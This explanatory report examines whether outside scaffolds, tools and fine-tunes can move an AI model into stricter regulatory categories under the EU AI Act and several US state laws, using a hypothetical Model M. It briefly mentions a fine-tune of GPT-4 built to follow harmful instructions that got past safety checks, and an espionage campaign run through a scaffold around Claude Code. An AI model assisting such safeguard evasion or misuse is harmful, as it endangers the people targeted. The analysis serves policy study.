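# Whether scaffolds, tools and fine-tunes built by others change an AI model's regulatory status after release

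## Models, scaffolds and the legal lines they can cross

An AI model's regulatory status is the legal category that determines which duties apply to the model or its developer. The European Union's AI Act, for example, sets rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and go into many different products. Every company that offers such a model in the EU has some basic obligations, such as publishing a summary of the training data. Models on a par with the most advanced ones fall into a stricter category, systemic-risk models, and the companies that offer them have extra duties. Smith, Stanley and colleagues (2024) list these duties in *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk*. The company must test the model, including by deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour, and must assess and reduce large-scale risks. It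 must also report serious incidents and secure the model and the machines that hold it. The fine for breaking the rules on general-purpose models can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Categories like these are hard to apply because other people start building on a model as soon as it is released. They write software around it, connect it to tools and train altered versions of it, and some of this work raises its scores on capability tests. A model that fell short of the stricter category at release may then appear to belong in it, even though its developer has done nothing since. Lawmakers have to decide whether the developer's legal category should change, who should take on any added duties, and how much a developer must know about what others do with its model.

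### What outsiders can do to a released model

A large AI model is essentially a file of numbers, called weights. Training sets their values, which then stay fixed unless someone trains the model further. The file does nothing by itself. Under Recital 97 of the AI Act, a model becomes an AI system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. ChatGPT, for example, is an AI system that contains GPT models.

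Developers release models in two main ways. In a hosted release, the weights stay on computers that the developer or a cloud company controls, and outsiders use the model over the internet, usually through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. In an open-weight release, anyone can download the weights and run the model on their own machines. A developer can stop serving a hosted model but cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

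The most common way to extend what a released model can do is to add a scaffold, also called a harness or an agent framework. This is software around the model that lets it plan, call tools, keep notes, retry and run for many steps, without changing its weights. A simple scaffold runs in a loop. It sends the model a goal and prompts it for the next step. If the reply contains code, the scaffold runs it, adds the result to the record of the job and sends the whole record back to the model. This repeats until the job is done or the budget runs out. More complex scaffolds divide the work among several copies of the model. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) also describes techniques in which the model produces several candidate solutions and a checker picks the best. Scaffolds can restrain a model as well as strengthen it. Britain's financial regulator,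 the FCA, uses the term "harness engineering" for the environment, controls and processes that make a model's outputs useful, safe and reliable.

Tools are outside resources that a scaffold lets the model use, such as a web browser, a program that runs code or a company database. A plugin is a ready-made tool that a user can switch on. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Big Sleep, a Google system that joined a language model to a code browser and a debugger. It was the first agent of its kind to find a "zero-day", a security flaw unknown to the software's maker. Google also developed the model in that case, but the paper cites several outside groups that have built systems for finding vulnerabilities. Most systems built on leading models do not meaningfully advance capability, according to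 the paper, so the regulatory problem comes from the minority that do.

A fine-tune is a version of a model whose weights someone has changed by further training, typically on far less data than the original training used. One example is Meditron, a medical adaptation of Meta's Llama models. Tools and fine-tunes can overlap slightly, since giving a model a search engine doesn't change its weights, but training it to use the search engine well does. The legal question is usually whether the weights changed. An outside party that changes someone else's model, for example by fine-tuning it, is a downstream modifier. One that builds a product or agent around a model it did not train is a system builder ("downstream provider" in EU law). Williams and colleagues use "downstream developer" for anyone who fine-tunes a model or builds scaffolding for it, so their proposals cover both groups.

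How much of this the original developer can see depends mostly on the kind of release.

| | Do the weights change? | Who can do it? | What can the developer see? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | No | Anyone with hosted access or a downloaded copy | Hosted: requests and replies, but not the scaffold's own code. Downloaded: nothing, unless the builder publishes it |
| Tools and plugins | No | Anyone with hosted access or a downloaded copy | Hosted: the model's requests to use a tool, and whatever results the scaffold sends back. Downloaded: nothing, unless the builder publishes it |
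| Fine-tune | Yes | Anyone with a downloaded copy; hosted customers only where the service offers fine-tuning | Hosted by the developer: the training data and the altered weights. Downloaded: nothing, unless the modifier publishes it |

A developer that hosts its own model is better placed than one that doesn't, but it still sees less than the table might suggest. Its logs record the traffic that a scaffold generates, but not the score if an outside group runs a test and marks the answers on its own computers. Access to the training data also doesn't guarantee that the developer understands a fine-tune. Williams and colleagues cite researchers who fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4 through its API to act on harmful instructions, using data that passed the checks meant to catch this.

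Hosting still makes a large difference to whether a developer can detect and disrupt misuse. Goemans and colleagues mention a Chinese state-sponsored group that built an elaborate scaffold around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in the autumn of 2025. Anthropic runs Claude as a hosted service and was able to disrupt the group's espionage campaign and publish an account of it. If the group had used a downloaded model on its own machines, no developer would have had any traffic to inspect.

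There are also far too many people doing such work for a developer to follow each of them. Williams and colleagues reported in early 2025 that Hugging Face, the main public library for downloading models, held over 900,000 of them, many apparently modified versions of earlier ones. That figure leaves out most scaffolds, which people share as ordinary code.

### Three kinds of trigger

Laws with stricter rules for the most powerful models need some event or fact that brings a model under those rules. Three kinds of trigger are in use or under discussion.

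Training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP belongs in its stricter regulatory category. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set its reporting threshold at 10^26. Lawmakers use compute as a rough proxy for capability because developers can estimate it before training starts and nobody has to agree on what the model can do.

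A capability trigger depends on what tests show a model can do. The EU also has one, but it sets no numerical threshold. Under Article 51, as reprinted in Prighter's *General-purpose AI models*, a model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities", which evaluators judge with suitable technical tools, "including indicators and benchmarks". The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* includes a proposal to make this more exact. It would take scores from a varied set of existing benchmarks and combine them into a general measure of capability using principal components analysis, a statistical method that condenses many related scores into a few numbers. The proposal has no legal force.

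The remaining trigger is designation, a regulator's decision to put a particular model into the stricter category. The European Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, even if the model is below the compute line. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* lists the criteria the Commission must weigh, starting with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data and the amount of training compute.

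### The case of Model M

Software built by others can raise a model's test score past a legal threshold after release. In a hypothetical case, a developer trains a general-purpose model, M, with 8×10^24 FLOP. M scores 60 on a capability test at release, and the law puts models that score 70 or more into a stricter category, so M carries only ordinary duties. Three months later, an outside group publishes a free agent framework. M scores 74 when run with the framework, although its weights have not changed.

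The test, the scores and the threshold of 70 are made up. No current law uses that threshold, and the AI Act refers to benchmarks without specifying a score.

Under a pure compute trigger, the framework cannot change M's status, because a scaffold does no training and so adds nothing to M's training compute, however much compute it takes to run. Goemans and colleagues note that, within limits, extra computing at the time of use can make up for less computing in training, but the extra computing does not count under a rule that covers only training operations. If the threshold is 10^25 FLOP, M is at four-fifths of it on release and stays there after the framework is added.

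Fine-tuning could in principle change this, because it is training. To bring M's total up to 10^25 FLOP, a modifier would have to add 2×10^24, a quarter of what the original developer used. Williams and colleagues put the typical cost of fine-tuning below 1% of the cost of training the original model. If compute follows roughly the same share, an ordinary fine-tune would add at most about 8×10^22 FLOP and leave the total near 8.1×10^24. However, the 1% figure comes from research published in 2023, and Goemans and colleagues observe that since late 2024 the later stages of training have taken far more resources at the leading companies, so an ambitious modifier today might well use much more compute. A regulator would also have to decide whether the modifier's operations count towards the developer's total, but outside these exceptions the rule gives consistent results.

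Under a capability trigger, the difficulty arises from the start, because nobody can measure a model without some arrangement for running it. M's measured capability is its score on a stated test with a stated scaffold, tools and running budget. Changing any of these may change the score. Elicitation is the effort a tester makes to bring out a model's best performance, and government testing bodies treat it as a normal part of the work. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of such bodies in ten jurisdictions. Its guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), warns that tests without effective elicitation can badly misjudge a model. It advises testers to record many settings, including how much reasoning the model may do before it answers, how many attempts it gets, and which company's servers it runs on, since different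 hosts can serve the same model with materially different capabilities.

So the 60 in M's release notes measured the weights together with whatever scaffold the developer had used. A second tester with more time or a better idea could have reported a higher number for the same weights on the same day.

A higher score can also overstate what a system can do, because a tester who keeps adjusting a scaffold against the questions used for the final score may end up with a scaffold that is good at those questions and little else. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls failure to separate the questions used for adjustment from those used for scoring one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Suppose the group behind the framework avoided this mistake and the 74 is sound. M plus the framework then has the capability that the legal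 threshold of 70 was meant to identify.

The framework is also free. Goemans and colleagues point out that, unlike a hosted model, a scaffold spreads without limit once people know how to build it. Anyone who can use M may have the stronger combination within days. If the framework works with other models, several that had stayed below 70 could pass it in the same week.

Designation would leave M's status to the regulator's judgement. The framework would make no difference if officials looked only at parameters, data and training compute, but it might decide M's status if they looked at what M can now do. Much also depends on the law's exact wording. The revoked US order covered models that showed dangerous levels of performance and also those that "could be easily modified to exhibit" them. Under wording like that, M might have qualified before anyone wrote the framework.

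The case leaves a regulator with three questions. The first is whether M's status changes at all, given that M itself is the same. The second is who owes the duties if it does: the developer, which trained M and may know nothing of the framework; the group that wrote the framework, which may be a few volunteers; or the companies that combine the two and sell the result. The third is when those duties begin. The date could be M's release, the framework's publication, the first sound test result above 70, the day the developer heard of that result, or the day a regulator ruled on it, and these may be months apart. Depending on the answers, the developer may have been breaking the law since release without knowing it, may have a new deadline to meet, or may have no new obligation.

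There are four main views on this question. Some people would count only the developer's own work, so M would keep the status it had at release whatever others built on it. Others would base status on measured capability, no matter who raised it, so M's score of 74 would move it into the stricter category. A third group would place the duties on whoever adds the capability, which here would mean the people who built the framework or the companies that deploy it. A fourth would require developers to judge M before release by what it could plausibly score after outsiders had worked on it.

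## The view that only the developer's own work should count

On this view, Model M's rise from 60 to 74 changes nothing for the company that trained it. The company chose the data, the amount of computing and the release date, but it did not write the agent framework, may never have heard of it, and could not have stopped strangers from publishing it. People who hold this view can accept that M does more with the framework than it did at release and still deny that its developer should answer for the difference.

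### The case for fixing status at training

A developer has no say in the software that other people later write for its model, so making it answer for that software seems unfair. It may also be unworkable. Many of the duties in the laws discussed below, such as publishing a report on the model, fall due at or before release. If M entered the stricter category three months after release, those deadlines would have passed before the duties applied to its developer. If the weights were downloadable, the developer could not withdraw the model while it caught up.

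The argument is weaker for a hosted model. A developer that learns of a dangerous framework can block accounts, restrict what the model will do or take it offline. So the developer has some control over outside improvements, though only those it knows about.

A fixed compute threshold also lets a company plan, because the company can estimate a language model's training compute in advance. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the weights) by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters and about 13 trillion training tokens comes out near 8×10^24 FLOP, which is M's figure. The company knows before it spends the money whether the model will exceed the threshold, and can budget for compliance or train something smaller. A score is harder to plan around, because it can depend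 on software that nobody has written yet. Compute is also easy to count and hard to fake, and legislators favour it for that reason, according to Rijo (2026) in *Explaining frontier model*.

The drawback is that a company can deliberately stay below the threshold. If the threshold is 10^26 FLOP, a developer can stop training at 9.9×10^25 and have much the same model with none of the duties.

A rule based on scores has a further difficulty because some scaffolds work with almost any model. The framework in M's case added 14 points. If it did the same for every model, those that had scored between 56 and 69 would reach 70 or more on the day the group published its code. A dozen developers might enter the stricter category together without having changed anything, and a better framework a month later could bring in a dozen more. A company could even publish a scaffold to push a rival's model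 over the threshold.

This last argument is weaker than it may seem, because if a free framework really gives a dozen models a dangerous capability, they all have it, however inconvenient that is for the regulator. But the argument does show that a regulator who relies on scores needs a way to handle sudden batches of new cases.

### Whose computing counts in California

Three US states have laws that come close to this view, and California's is the oldest. Governor Gavin Newsom signed *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53) on September 29, 2025. It applies to developers of "frontier models", which are foundation models (the state-law term for general-purpose models) trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The total includes the first round of training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications the developer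 applies" to an earlier foundation model.

Under the statute, an outsider's fine-tuning does not push the original developer towards the threshold, because the only modifications that count are those "the developer applies". Someone who read only summaries of the law could conclude otherwise. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes the total as including material modifications "applied to the model", and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* refers to cumulative compute from initial training and later fine-tuning or modifications. A scaffold adds nothing to the total, whoever writes it.

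The definition of a frontier developer is narrower still. It covers only "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model", and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing to meet the threshold. Because intention counts, a company can be covered from the start of a training run. The definition excludes most outside modifiers because the computing must be the person's own. If a firm downloads a model trained with 2×10^26 FLOP and fine-tunes it with another 10^24, its version is probably a frontier model, since the total includes the original run. But the firm itself used only 1% of the threshold, so it is not a frontier developer and has no duties under the Act.

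The word "probably" is needed because SB 53 defines "frontier developer" but not "developer" alone. A lawyer could argue that "the developer" means only the company that did the original training, so an outsider's additions would never count towards any total. The fine-tuning firm is not covered under either reading. The table below applies the definitions to four cases.

| Party | FLOP this party used | Total FLOP in the model | Is it a frontier model? | Is this party a frontier developer? |
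|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of Model M | 8×10^24 | 8×10^24 | No | No |
| Developer that trains a model with 9×10^25 and later adds 2×10^25 | 1.1×10^26 | 1.1×10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| Outside firm that adds 2×10^25 to another company's 9×10^25 model | 2×10^25 | 1.1×10^26 | Probably | No |
| Outside firm that adds 10^24 to another company's 2×10^26 model | 10^24 | 2.01×10^26 | Probably | No |

When the outside firm adds 2×10^25 FLOP to another company's model, the total exceeds 10^26 FLOP, but neither company has used that much alone, so there may be a frontier model with no frontier developer. If one company had done the same work, the Act would cover it.

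Most of the heavier duties fall on a "large frontier developer", a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The revenue test means outsiders can indirectly change a developer's category. If popular agent frameworks bring a frontier developer enough paying customers to raise its revenue above $500 million, it becomes a large frontier developer the next year. This could not happen to M's developer, because it is not a frontier developer.

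Outside software affects how much work a covered developer's duties under SB 53 involve, though not whether the developer has those duties. The law defines deploying a model as making it available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", so the legislature plainly expected customers to build on these models. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a foreseeable risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition excludes harm from a model combined with other software only if the model "did not materially contribute" to the harm. A large frontier developer may therefore have to consider what its model could do inside someone else's agent.

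### Modified versions and the yearly review

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The basic report gives the release date, the supported languages and types of output, the intended uses, any general restrictions and a way to contact the company. Large frontier developers must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators.

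SB 53 does not define "substantially modified". Large frontier developers must explain in their published frameworks how they decide when a change is big enough to need a new report, so each company writes its own test. Smaller frontier developers do not have to publish a framework, so they need not put a test in writing. When an outsider fine-tunes a downloaded model and releases the result, the original developer owes no new report because it has not deployed anything.

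Hosted fine-tuning is harder to classify. Suppose a bank fine-tunes a frontier model through the developer's own service. The bank supplies the data, but the developer's computers train the modified model and run it for the bank. The developer is arguably making a modified version available to a third party, which is how SB 53 defines deployment. It would then have to produce a report if the change was substantial, so the answer again depends on the developer's own test for what is substantial.

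By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It must consider whether people can tell, before they train or deploy a model, that a definition covers them, how complex that judgement is, and whether anyone other than the developer can verify it.

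The first two considerations favour compute over a score that outside scaffolds can raise and that changes with the test setup. Verification by others favours compute less clearly, because outsiders can usually only estimate how much compute a company used, whereas anyone with access to a model can run a public test on it.

The department can only make recommendations. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covers, but according to an analysis by the California State Assembly, lawmakers replaced this power with the yearly report. Any change to the threshold therefore needs a new law.

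### What New York and Illinois do differently

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, approved major changes to the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on March 27, 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amended Act as closely tracking California's law. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) contains the same definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer as California's law, including the words "the developer applies". It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

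The original RAISE Act also covered some models made by distillation, in which a company trains a smaller model on a larger one or on its outputs so that the smaller model gains similar abilities. According to a client alert on Mondaq, a model distilled from a frontier model counted as a frontier model itself if its computing cost more than $5 million. But the duties applied only to companies that had spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models, so a small outside group would have been exempt. The amended Act has no distillation clause, so a distilled model now seems to count only if its own training passes 10^26 FLOP. The amended Act also replaces the spending test with a revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes.

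New York has also added a provision that nothing in the Act prevents a large frontier developer from arguing that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for harm. A developer could use this to blame the author of a dangerous scaffold, although the Act gives that author no duties. The state office in charge can make rules to implement the Act and may consider extra reporting requirements, but the Act gives it no express power to change the compute threshold. From 2028, the office will include any changes it recommends to the law in its yearly report.

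Illinois followed in July 2026. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier developer as a person who trains a frontier model, or initiates its training, "using computing power that meets the technical specifications" for such a model. This wording is a little looser than California's, which requires the person to have used the computing power. The Illinois phrase more naturally describes the person's own training, which would exclude light fine-tuners, as in California. A regulator who wanted to reach them could try to argue that it covers all the computing power used to train the model.

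Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit of each large frontier developer. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives January 1, 2028 as the start date for both the audits and the published frameworks. An auditor could check whether a company had followed its own test for a substantially modified version. Neither of the other states requires an independent check of this. But the audit covers only the developer's own compliance, and a software framework published by outsiders does not trigger one. The state's first report with any recommended changes is due by January 1, 2029.

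### No federal answer

No federal rule in force in late 2026 settles whether outside improvements change a developer's status. The closest is an executive order President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) reported that companies can choose to give the government access to "covered frontier models" up to 30 days before wider release. Federal agencies had until August 1 to develop classified tests of cyber capability and decide what result makes a model covered, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026).

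The order therefore uses a capability trigger and is less predictable than the state laws. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the order leaves "advanced cyber capabilities" undefined, though developers can ask the government whether a model is in scope. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) adds that officials may be able to widen or narrow the scope without public notice. In principle, a scaffold that improved a model's hacking skills could affect its results on such tests. But the system is voluntary and deals with access before release, so it imposes no new duties on a developer whose released model improves later.

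Congress has considered broader rules. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) covered a House draft in June. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described Senate negotiations in September over a duty of care for AI companies. The Senate draft would also override state AI laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, so Congress could remove California's rule without replacing it. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, still listed which companies to cover among the choices facing California and described the federal government as grappling with similar questions.

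### When nobody has the stricter duties

Model M is far outside all three state laws. Its developer used 8×10^24 FLOP, which is 8% of the 10^26 threshold, and the framework does not change that figure. Fine-tuning would bring M's total past the threshold only if someone added more than 9.2×10^25 FLOP, over eleven times the compute used in the original training. A modifier that added slightly more than this would still have used less than 10^26 FLOP itself, so it would not be a frontier developer in California or New York.

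The main objection to this view is that M with the framework may be as capable as models that the law treats strictly, yet nobody has the stricter duties. M's developer used too little compute, and neither the group behind the framework nor the companies that sell the combination trained anything. Nobody has to publish an assessment of what M can now do, and these laws don't require anyone to tell the state if it causes a disaster. In California, even a company already covered because of a larger model would only be "encouraged" to report an incident involving a model the size of M.

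California's legislature acknowledged this risk in the findings at the start of SB 53, which state that it wants to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but that their models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. The laws rely mainly on disclosure, which makes the gap less serious, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right place to start with a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. But Ziosi describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy. If the models that outsiders have made dangerous fall below the threshold, the state will have the least evidence about the cases that should prompt it to change the law.

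Defenders of the view can reply that lawmakers should revise the threshold from time to time. This keeps the benefits of a known number, because companies get notice of each change. But revising a law is slow, and anyone can download a new framework on the day it appears. Revision is also imprecise, because a threshold low enough for M would cover many other models, whether or not the framework improved them. To cover M, California would have to cut its threshold by a factor of more than 12, to below the EU's 10^25 FLOP. Rijo cites a count by the research group Epoch AI, which found 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025, including GPT-4, from March 2023. Periodic revision works better when the whole field is improving than when one scaffold makes a few models much stronger.

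Another reply is to rely on laws about what people do with AI. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both leave duties under other laws in place. Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* notes that prosecutors already use statutes on computer hacking, wire fraud and identity theft against crimes committed with AI. Some states are also considering rules for particular uses, such as companion chatbots and automated decisions (ZwillGen, 2025). These laws apply regardless of a model's training compute, so M's ordinary status would not protect a criminal who used M with the framework. This is a good answer for fraud and most hacking, but it is much less convincing for an attack that could kill more than 50 people, because the stricter duties are meant to find the danger beforehand and the attacker may be anonymous or abroad.

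Lawmakers could also leave the developer's status unchanged and regulate system builders directly, such as a company that runs M inside a powerful agent and sells the result. This is the most direct reply to the objection, since it would put someone under a duty without holding M's developer responsible for strangers' work. The EU has partly done this for modifiers, who become providers of a new model when their training compute exceeds a third of the original's. That rule still depends on training compute, so it would not reach the people who wrote M's framework. None of the three states has adopted this approach, and their laws give duties to modifiers and framework writers only if they are frontier developers themselves.

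## The view that status should follow measured capability, whoever raised it

People who want status to follow measured capability start from a gap in the US state laws, under which a model can become dangerous after release while nobody has the stricter duties. If the stricter category exists because some models can help cause serious harm, they argue, status should depend on what people can do with a model today, because that determines the public's risk. Model M's score of 60 at release does not protect someone attacked with the help of M and the free agent framework. They would therefore put M in the stricter category once a sound test scores it at 74, whoever wrote the framework.

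The score at release may understate a model's capability, because the developer may have tested it with a poor scaffold. A rule that fixed status at that score would reward careless testing, since a low result would spare the developer stricter duties for as long as the model was in use. If status follows later measurements, careless testing only delays those duties.

Training compute is not a safe substitute for testing. A European Commission spokesperson, quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, said the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that "frontier capabilities can also be reached with less compute". The think tank CERRE (2025) argues that the EU's compute thresholds may soon be a poor proxy for risk.

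Reclassifying M means that somebody now has to assess the risk, and the developer usually knows the model best. It need not mean that the developer did anything wrong. American regulators similarly classify a dam by the harm its failure would cause. If other people build houses in the valley below an old dam, regulators may reclassify it as high-hazard, and its owner may have to pay for expensive work.

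### The ways into the EU's stricter category

The EU's AI Act partly follows this view. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, current to July 27, 2026, a model has systemic-risk status if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities.

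The European Commission's text of *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the first condition, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue in the same notification that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the systemic-risk category. The Commission can also designate a model it has not been notified about, with or without a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel. It must publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date.

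Annex XIII of the Act, reproduced in full at artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the criteria for designation. Most describe the model or its training. Point (e) covers benchmarks and other evaluations of capability, including the model's "level of autonomy and scalability" and "the tools it has access to". The wording places no condition on who supplied the tools. Under points (f) and (g), which concern reach, the Commission must presume that a model has a high impact on the EU market once it has been made available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU, and must also consider the number of registered end-users.

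Only general-purpose models can be designated, so a dangerous specialised model can fall outside the rules. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) examined a protein-design model trained with about 10^24 FLOP. They judged that it could make four of the seven steps towards a biological attack easier, and Annex XIII mentions biological sequences as a type of input and output. But the Commission's usual test for a general-purpose model is whether it can generate language, or images or video from text, and ESM3 works with proteins. Qureshi and colleagues concluded that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present. A scaffold that let a chatbot operate ESM3 would make the pair easier to use, but probably wouldn't make ESM3 itself general-purpose. This obstacle doesn't apply to M, which is already a general-purpose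 model.

Lawyers also disagree about whether capability is enough. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that high-impact capabilities are necessary for systemic-risk status but not sufficient, because the model must also pose a systemic risk as the Act defines it. If that is right, M's new score would not be enough, and the Commission would also have to show that M could cause large-scale harm, for example to public health or security.

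### Whether an outside scaffold is enough

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission reads these articles. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the articles authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Three passages matter for scaffolds.

The most important concerns the duty to notify. The Commission can add benchmarks to the Act through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that changes details of a law without reopening all of it. Until it does, only compute triggers notification under the guidelines, through either the 10^25 FLOP threshold or a similar rule for companies that modify an existing high-capability model. M used 8×10^24 FLOP in training. Its developer should keep counting any further compute it spends on training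 M, but on the Commission's reading it does not have to report that M now scores 74.

The wording of Article 52 is arguably broader than the Commission's reading of it. It requires notification when a model meets the first condition in Article 51, which is about capabilities, and does not limit this duty to models that meet the compute threshold. A court could therefore decide that a developer must notify once it knows that its model matches the most advanced models when run with somebody else's framework. The Commission's reading is easier to follow, because there is no official test for when a model has reached that level.

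In another passage, the Commission "strongly" advises developers who are above the compute threshold and want to contest their classification to supply anything that bears on the model's capabilities, including "expected tool use" and how much text the model can handle at once. This suggests that officials will take a browser and a program that runs code into account if the developer expects people to connect the model to them. However, "expected" points to what the developer can foresee when it notifies the Commission, which may not include a framework that strangers publish three months later.

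The guidelines also cover facts that change after a successful challenge. Suppose M was trained with 1.2×10^25 FLOP, and its developer persuaded the Commission that M was well behind the most advanced models. The developer must notify the Commission again if there is a "substantial change in any of the facts" behind that decision. A framework that lifted M's scores to the level of the best models could well be such a change, and the guidelines don't require the developer to have caused it. The Commission could then reverse its decision and put M in the stricter category. Awkwardly, a developer who gave the Commission a detailed account of expected tool use would have more facts to monitor than one who said little.

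So an outside scaffold alone can probably move a model into the category today, but in practice only through a Commission decision. The Commission could designate a model below 10^25 FLOP, such as M, under Annex XIII. If a model is above the threshold but its developer won an exemption, the Commission could reverse the exemption after a new notification. A model above the threshold without an exemption is already in the category.

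No court has decided whether a stranger's framework counts towards the capabilities of "the model". Recital 97 of the Act distinguishes a model from the system around it, and M's developer could argue that the framework belongs to the system. The Commission could reply that Annex XIII mentions tools and autonomy, which make little sense for weights alone. It could also cite Recital 111, which recognises that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better after its release, or when deployers interact with it. That wording fits the idea that the framework revealed a capability M already had.

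The Commission's case would be strongest for a free framework that works with the ordinary version of M, because anyone with access to M also has access to the combination. It would be weaker for a private system that one bank built and kept on its own computers. M might score 74 with that system too, but it would be odd to call the bank's software a tool that M generally has access to.

### When the duties begin and when they can end

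Designation makes clear when the stricter duties begin for M's developer. Under the guidelines, they begin when the Commission informs the developer of its decision. Suppose the group publishes its framework on March 1, a sound test shows the score of 74 on April 1, and the Commission informs the developer of M's designation on July 1. The developer has the stricter duties from July 1 and was not in breach of them before then.

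The rule is harsher for a developer that should have notified the Commission and didn't. Its duties date from the moment the model met the condition, and it can be fined for failing to notify. On the Commission's reading, this cannot happen to M's developer, which had no duty to notify. If a court adopted the broader reading of Article 52, the developer might find that its duties had begun months earlier, perhaps on a date that nobody could identify. The guidelines give no separate starting date for a developer whose exemption the Commission reverses.

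Leaving the category takes longer than entering it. M's developer could not ask for a reassessment until January 1, six months after designation, and would need "objective, detailed and new reasons" that had arisen since the decision. If the Commission refused on March 1, the developer could not ask again until September 1.

The release of much stronger models by other companies might be a good enough reason, since M would no longer match the most advanced ones. The developer would be less likely to succeed by blocking the framework on its own servers. When a developer contests its initial classification, the Commission does not accept safety measures as grounds for leaving a model out. It treats them as part of what the category requires, and would probably do the same in a reassessment.

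A six-month wait protects officials from repeated requests, but it is a long time in this field. M's score could rise overnight and subject its developer to the stricter duties a few months later. If the framework then turned out to work badly outside the test, the developer might have to meet those duties for six months before it could formally ask for relief.

### Relative lines and fixed lines

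M passed a fixed line of 70 in the original example. The EU's line is relative, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the ones recorded in the most advanced models. The Commission says in its guidelines that it expects this level to change as capabilities increase.

A scaffold that improves every model equally can push many of them past a fixed line, but it leaves their order unchanged, so it may not move any of them past a relative one. Suppose M scores 60 and the weakest model still counted among the most advanced scores 80. The relative line is then 80, and it moves when that model's score changes or when better models replace it. The table shows what happens to M under each rule.

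| Situation | M's score | Past a fixed line of 70? | Relative line | Past the relative line? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M at release | 60 | No | 80 | No |
| The framework adds 14 points to every model | 74 | Yes | 94 | No |
| The framework adds 14 points to M alone | 74 | Yes | 80 | No |
| The framework adds 22 points to M alone | 82 | Yes | 80 | Yes |
| A year later, M still scores 82 but the best models have improved | 82 | Yes | 90 | No |

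A 14-point gain is not enough under the relative rule, even if M is the only model to benefit. The Commission would have little reason to designate M based on its capability unless the framework closed most of the gap between M and the leading models.

The comparison is fair only if testers treat all the models alike. If officials compared M's score with the new framework to the leaders' published scores without it, M could seem to have caught up when it had not. The Act's word "recorded" does not specify which scaffold the leading models should be tested with. Tests with a maximum score can also make weaker models appear to close the gap, because a model that scores 95 out of 100 cannot gain 14 points, however much the framework helps it.

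If the aim is to protect the public, a relative line has a weakness, because a model's users can do just as much damage whether or not other models have improved too. In the second row of the table, M has become more capable in the way that a fixed threshold of 70 was supposed to identify. In the last row, M drops out of the category without becoming any less dangerous. The strongest argument for following measured capability therefore supports a fixed line, at least for specific dangers such as help with biological weapons.

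The case for the EU's approach is that people understand the newest capabilities least. By the time many models can do something, defenders have had longer to prepare and regulators know more about it. A relative threshold also keeps the category from growing to include almost every model. These are reasonable arguments for a category based on general capability, but they depend on society adapting, which is easier to believe about software flaws than about pathogens.

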